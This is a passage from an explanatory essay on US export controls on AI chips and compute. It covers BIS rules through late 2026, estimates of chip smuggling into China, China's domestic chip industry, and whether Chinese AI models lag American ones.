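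Buchanan had also wanted the government to supply computing power to academic researchers, who could not afford to train models at the scale large companies did. The domestic effort was much smaller than the effort abroad. A federal task force began work in 2021 on a National AI Research Resource, a shared supply of computing power and data, and in January 2023 it proposed spending $2.6 billion over six years. That is about $430 million a year, slightly less than Lohn and Musser's estimate of the cost of training a single model at the end of 2021 if the old growth trend had continued.

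The National Science Foundation opened a pilot of the National AI Research Resource in January 2024, as required by the executive order that set the reporting threshold. The pilot relied on computing time and other contributions from government agencies and companies. It gave researchers access to machines they could not otherwise have used, but it could not give universities as much computing power as the leading laboratories had. Universities may have lacked talent more than computing power, since the researchers who answered CSET's 2022 survey named talent more often. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for a lasting successor to the pilot.

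### What the Trump administration kept

President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on his first day in office in January 2025, which ended the reporting threshold. In May, after protests from industry and allied governments, BIS announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Framework, but it did not formally withdraw most of the framework until November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that in the meantime companies could not be sure which parts still applied, because some parts had restated earlier BIS guidance.

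The restrictions on China survived, but in January 2026 BIS relaxed them for one class of chips. Its new rule (Federal Register, 2026) replaced near-automatic refusal with case-by-case review for chips that score below 21,000 and exchange data with their memory at less than 6,500 gigabytes per second. BIS had not counted memory speed in 2022. The best-known chip in this class is Nvidia's H200, which has faster memory than the H100 but the same score, about 15,800. That is about three times the score of the A800, which BIS had stopped Nvidia from selling to China in 2023.

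The exporter must show that American customers will not wait longer for their orders, and an independent laboratory in the United States must test samples from each shipment. The buyer must screen the people who use the chips remotely. Total shipments of a product to China and Macau cannot exceed half the number sold for use in the United States. BIS expected only about 100 more licence applications a year.

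In 2020, Buchanan wanted to keep China reliant on foreign chips. In one respect, this rule is closer to that aim than his own administration's policy was. BIS gave a different reason for the change, saying that American leadership in AI benefits national security.

### Controlling use as well as shipment

All these rules left a large gap, because a company can use a chip without owning it. A Chinese developer could rent Nvidia's chips in a Malaysian data centre, send its data there over the internet and receive a trained model, without the chips ever entering China. BIS had decided in 2009 that its export rules did not cover providing computing capacity in this way, and it confirmed that position in 2014, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The think tank CNAS (2025) urged the government to prevent Chinese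 access to American and allied compute where it could bring a significant military or strategic advantage, which is a broader aim than stopping shipments.

On November 19, 2026, BIS introduced a rule that requires companies anywhere in the world to get a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies based in China. The rule also applies if the data centre's customers have an ultimate parent in China, or are from Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. "Significant" means more than 12 million points on the scale BIS uses for single chips, or about 760 H200s. Linked data centres count as one, so an operator can't avoid the limit by spreading a customer's work across several connected sites.

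The limit allows ordinary business use but not the training of a leading model. At 16 bits per operation, 12 million points correspond to 7.5 × 10^17 operations per second. If the chips achieve a third of that speed, the training times are:

GPT-3: 3.14 × 10^23 / 2.5 × 10^17 ≈ 1.3 million seconds, or about two weeks

A model at the old reporting threshold: 10^26 / 2.5 × 10^17 = 400 million seconds, or nearly 13 years

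The rule controls the use of compute because whether a chip needs a licence can depend on who runs programs on it, even if the chip stays in the same building. Morrison Foerster points out that the requirement also applies when a data centre changes the use of its chips after the original export, even if the current owner was not involved in that sale. A centre that already provides significant compute to customers who trigger the requirement has 90 days to obtain a licence. Legally, though, BIS still regulates the movement of goods. It has made the customer's identity a condition on the export or transfer of the chips, and has not declared that renting out a computer is an export.

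BIS also added licence requirements for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand because of the risk that buyers there would divert them. It exempted American companies' own operations in those countries if the exporter reports the transactions. The Trump administration had dropped the worldwide system of country limits, but with these rules it again controlled chip exports to countries other than China.

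The official language has changed since 2022, when the government could defend its rule without predicting very powerful AI. In its announcement, BIS (2026) called the products "super intelligence (SI) chips" and disclosed that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule. By then, officials with no connection to Buchanan's group had adopted compute as the thing to control, which shows that the idea had outlasted the people who brought it into government. But these officials had also inherited the legal framework for controlling it, so their choice is only weak evidence that the idea was correct.

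Controlling how chips are used is harder than controlling where they are shipped. Customs officers can inspect a shipment, but a data centre's operator has to find out who ultimately owns each customer and add up the compute that all such customers use. The licence requirement applies only if the company supplying or transferring the chips has "knowledge" of the prohibited use, so the rule's effect will depend largely on how thoroughly companies investigate customers they have a financial incentive to keep.

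## Have the controls given the United States the leverage he expected?

The United States has several times as much computing power as China, but its best models are only months ahead. How much export controls have contributed to either lead depends on how well the last three premises of the leverage argument hold: that allied countries dominate the supply of chips and chipmaking equipment, that governments can write and enforce effective controls, and that the controls hurt China's AI more than they help its chip industry.

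### Who designs, makes and runs the chips

The allied share of the world market for chipmaking equipment has barely changed. Buchanan wrote in 2020 that firms from Japan, the Netherlands and the United States had more than 90 percent of the market. American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* puts the share of the United States, Europe and Japan at 89 percent for 2024. The comparison is rough, because the later figure measures where companies add value to the machines and covers all of Europe.

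Chinese toolmakers' share of their home market has grown. CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* puts it at 10 to 15 percent before the allies tightened their controls. It rose from 25 percent in 2024 to 35 percent in 2025, though most of the recent growth probably came from machines for older kinds of chip. Factories print the most advanced chips with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML sells. Chinese scientists have reportedly built one using parts from older ASML machines, but they would still have to make it reliable enough for mass production.

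China also still imports most of its chips. Buchanan put the imported share at 84 percent. CSIS estimates that domestic production met about 30 percent of demand in 2025, which implies that imports met roughly 70 percent. The Chinese government had aimed for domestic production to meet about 70 percent.

Those figures cover every kind of chip, including the cheap ones in cars and appliances. For AI chips, the American share depends on what an analyst counts. Chips designed by US firms provided 96 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and Nvidia's alone provided 67 percent, but these figures include chips outside the United States, such as Nvidia chips in Beijing. The US government's power over chips made in Taiwan also depends on Taiwan's cooperation.

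Counting chips by location gives a lower American share. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs records and data on Chinese production to estimate that 72 percent of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China. Neither count shows who uses the chips. Nvidia chips in Malaysia count as American by design and Malaysian by location, even if a Chinese company rents them.

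Market shares inside China can also mislead. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60 percent* reports that Chinese makers delivered 1.65 million AI chips, and CSIS cites a forecast that they will supply half the country's AI chip market in 2026. But the domestic share grows when fewer foreign chips arrive, even if local output stays small, and chip counts don't reflect how fast each chip is. Epoch AI expects Huawei, a leading Chinese chip designer, to produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. Even that comparison can overstate what China's factories produce, because Huawei obtained some of its processors from TSMC, Taiwan's leading chipmaker, through companies that hid the real customer.

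### What got through

In 2020, Buchanan supported his claim that export controls can work with one example, a blocked machine. Chips have been much harder to block. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that by the end of 2025 smugglers had brought computing power equivalent to 660,000 Nvidia H100s into China, about a third of the country's total. The 90 percent range is 290,000 to 1.6 million.

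Epoch AI reached this figure by blending two estimates. One starts with the allegations in indictments and news reports, which add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI assumed that roughly a quarter of smuggling comes to light, based partly on research on tax evasion and corporate fraud. Dividing 282,000 by a quarter would give more than 1.1 million, but the median is about 530,000 because Epoch AI discounted allegations that may be false and chips that may never have reached China.

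The other estimate multiplies the number of dealers in China's grey market by the number of chips each of them sells. For 2024, Epoch AI assumed between 38 and 150 dealers, each selling about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. The median estimate, which also allows for chips that bypass the dealers, is about 700,000.

These results are close to earlier ones, but the agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the estimates were independent. CNAS had estimated 140,000 smuggled chips for 2024 alone, and an analyst at ChinaTalk put the cumulative total at 452,000 H100-equivalents. The ChinaTalk analyst started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI modelled its grey-market calculation on CNAS's.

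Trade statistics are more independent evidence. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with smuggling, though two countries' trade figures often disagree for other reasons. In *No Red Flags*, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) report from their firm's own data that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. If an H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, that is roughly a million H100s, which is within Epoch AI's range.

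Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, shows how hard it is to establish what happened even in a large case. Bloomberg found that the company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but when Nvidia checked the company's sites, it found equipment equivalent to about 86,000. Epoch AI counts the missing 50,000 as 111,000 H100-equivalents, because most were newer and faster models, but allows for the possibility that none reached China.

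On November 23, 2026, BIS moved to put Megaspeed and six other companies in Southeast Asia on the Entity List. They now need a licence for anything covered by US export law, and BIS will normally refuse it. BIS cited a "significant risk" of diversion. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) points out that BIS did not say any had occurred. Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing, according to *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026).

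The case also raises doubts about the government's willingness to act. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) cites reports that the Commerce Department paused its investigation after Nvidia's general counsel contacted BIS, and that it delayed the listing for months. The department acted only after Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had briefly lost his job over leaks about his relationship with a Megaspeed executive.

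Buchanan rejects the argument that the government can't enforce such rules. It "should do this and could do this", he told ChinaTalk, and he would have strengthened enforcement along with the controls. The smuggling estimates don't prove him wrong, because the agency in charge of enforcement was one he considers chronically underfunded. But his 2020 argument relied on controls that real agencies would have to enforce, and their enforcement has been poor.

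Renting chips abroad was generally legal until November 2026, so that gap was in the rules, not their enforcement. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026) relays a South China Morning Post report that Chinese companies' access to foreign cloud computing equals 1 million H100s in 2026 and will reach 2.8 million by the end of 2027. A press-reported projection deserves less weight than Epoch AI's documented estimate, but the 2026 figure is larger than the median estimate of all chips smuggled through 2025.

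ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates China's total at about 2.7 million H100-equivalents by adding up legal shipments, smuggled chips, domestic production and rented Western capacity. A colleague separately estimated how much compute China's AI workloads require, and ChinaTalk reports his result as 2.8 million. He concedes that this method involves more guesswork and that both numbers could be wrong in ways that happen to cancel out.

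The allies were also slow to restrict equipment, which Buchanan had considered the most promising target. Citing a sales chart, ChinaTalk's host told him that exports of chipmaking equipment to China had doubled after the controls began. The host said this was partly because BIS could restrict one factory while another across the street kept buying. China remains the world's largest market for this equipment.

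According to the American Enterprise Institute's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026), the allies have kept EUV machines out of China, but Chinese chipmakers still acquire older ones that use deep ultraviolet light. SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, adapted these older machines to make 7-nanometre chips in 2022 by splitting each fine pattern into several coarser ones and printing them one over another. The extra steps take time and spoil more chips, but CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* describes the result as well beyond what experts had thought possible. Buchanan's preference for equipment controls has therefore been fully tested only with EUV machines, where it has done well.

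### Did the controls strengthen China's chip industry?

Huang argues that tighter controls would make China self-reliant sooner and waste a chance to keep it dependent on American chips. He has a commercial interest in this conclusion, but Buchanan gave almost the same warning in 2020.

CSIS's account of China's localisation drive explains how this can happen. For decades Beijing urged Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips, but they resisted because foreign ones were better. The controls gave them a reason to switch, since they might lose a foreign supplier at any time. The new customers gave domestic chipmakers revenue and practical experience that subsidies alone had not provided. At least nine Chinese firms have now shipped or taken orders for more than 10,000 AI chips each. Alibaba has reportedly delivered over 100,000 of a model that it compares to Nvidia's H20, a chip designed to comply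 with the earlier export rules.

Supporters of the controls reply that China wanted self-reliance anyway. CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* cites a 2015 Chinese roadmap that set targets for replacing foreign equipment, including half of the machines used to make some older chips by 2020. China has put an estimated $150 billion of public money into its chip industry since 2014, and much of that effort began before the controls. The dispute is therefore about how much the controls sped China up, and the rise in local toolmakers' market share suggests that they had an effect.

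Huang's remedy, selling China more chips, is more doubtful than his diagnosis. After the United States lifted its restrictions on the H20 in July 2025, China restricted imports of the chip. When the United States later approved the more powerful H200, China encouraged companies to avoid American chips "unless absolutely necessary". Huang could answer that the controls created this distrust, but if they did, selling more chips now would not easily restore the dependence that Buchanan hoped to preserve.

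Despite the spur, Chinese factories remain short of advanced capacity. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* reports that the equipment controls have kept SMIC stuck at 7 nanometres, and rates the best American AI chips as about five times as powerful as Huawei's. Buchanan's 2020 article doesn't mention memory, but Epoch AI's analysis of Huawei identifies a shortage of high-bandwidth memory as the immediate limit on production. If Huawei could use only Chinese-made memory, its output might stay at about 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. Epoch AI expects the shortage to ease by 2030, but thinks Huawei's chips will still be three to four years behind.

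Rhodium Group's scenarios, published on December 2, 2026, show how much depends on Chinese production. They compare the compute installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese firms under a looser and a stricter US policy. The looser policy would let Chinese companies rent American chips through the largest US cloud providers. The stricter one would crack down on smuggling and remote access and withdraw H200 export licences.

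| US policy | US lead in 2027 | Lead in 2030 if Chinese production grows slowly | Lead in 2030 if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looser | 7x | 5x | 3x |
| Stricter | 12x | 17x | 5x |

Whether Chinese production grows slowly or quickly, the stricter policy leaves the United States further ahead. But Huang argues that a stricter policy itself makes Chinese production grow faster. If he is entirely right, the fair comparison is between a looser policy with slow growth and a stricter one with fast growth. The stricter policy would then give a larger lead in 2027, but both would give a lead of 5x in 2030. If Chinese production would grow at the same pace under both policies, the stricter one helps the United States much more. Rhodium Group considers a muddled course between the two policies most likely.

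Analysts get very different ratios when they count only new chips. The think tank IFP estimated that the United States would obtain 31 times as much AI compute as China in 2026 with no exports or smuggling, but less than four times as much if Nvidia could sell China the B30A, one of its newer chips. These numbers don't contradict Rhodium Group's, because a country's purchases in one year can vary far more than its accumulated total.

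### From more compute to better models

American developers have built every model at the frontier of Epoch AI's capabilities index since 2023. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. In 2026 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier. The agency also concluded that the gap was widening. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* reports that independent measurements show a roughly constant gap, and suggests that the agency may have a political agenda.

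Other measures make the race look closer. In April, Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) reported that Stanford's AI Index put the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7 percent. A gap that small could still mean a lag of several months, because several months of progress may add only a few points to a test score. In July the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which ranked third on a widely used independent index, behind one model each from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). Both American companies have since released stronger models. By late November, Ahmed (2026) was warning of a gap of up to nine months in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.

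A lead of seven months is short for a country with so much more compute. Epoch AI's shares by location, 72 percent and 10 percent, give the United States about a sevenfold advantage. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given result to a third each year, a developer with a seventh of the leader's compute would need this long to match the leader's present model:

log 7 / log 3 ≈ 1.8 years

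Even if the compute needed fell to a tenth each year, the delay would be about ten months. However, national totals are a poor guide to what one laboratory can use. *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that China needs only enough compute in one place for a single laboratory to keep up, and that it could match the largest American training runs of the time, which used about 100,000 chips. Matching the largest runs has since become harder. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has only 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2. Chinese developers can also rent chips abroad and train their models on the output of American ones, and neither shows up in a count of chips inside China.

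The compute shortage may hurt Chinese laboratories more after training than during it. The American Enterprise Institute argues that they lack the compute to serve their models to users around the world. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together. Lower prices and foreign customers' distrust could explain part of that difference, but a shortage of inference compute also limits how much a company can sell, however good its model is.

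Nobody can observe how Chinese AI would have developed without the controls. A steady gap of about seven months could mean the controls made little difference, or that they stopped Chinese developers from catching up. Comparing the years before and after 2022 doesn't help much, because ChatGPT appeared less than two months after the first chip rule and set off a surge of spending in both countries. The controls also took effect gradually and left large loopholes. China bought an estimated 790,000 of Nvidia's A800 and H800 chips before BIS closed that route in 2023, and later almost $18 billion worth of H20s. The record is therefore evidence about partial restrictions more than about the "maximalist" ones Buchanan says he favoured. American Action Forum draws a modest lesson from the Cold War, when Western export controls delayed the other side in getting technology but did not stop it.

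Defending the policy to ChinaTalk, Buchanan said the best case for a lead in computing power is that "it buys us time", and that a country that wastes the time gets "zero points". He divides the competition with China into building the best models, spreading them around the world, and using them in national security. Computing power helps most with the first, and he thinks the United States could win there and still fall behind. He compares this to the tank, which Britain and France invented during the First World War and Germany used to overrun much of Europe in the Second. In 2020 he had written about the lead as an advantage to preserve. By late 2025 he thought its value depended on how quickly the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies adopted what American companies had built, which export controls cannot speed up.
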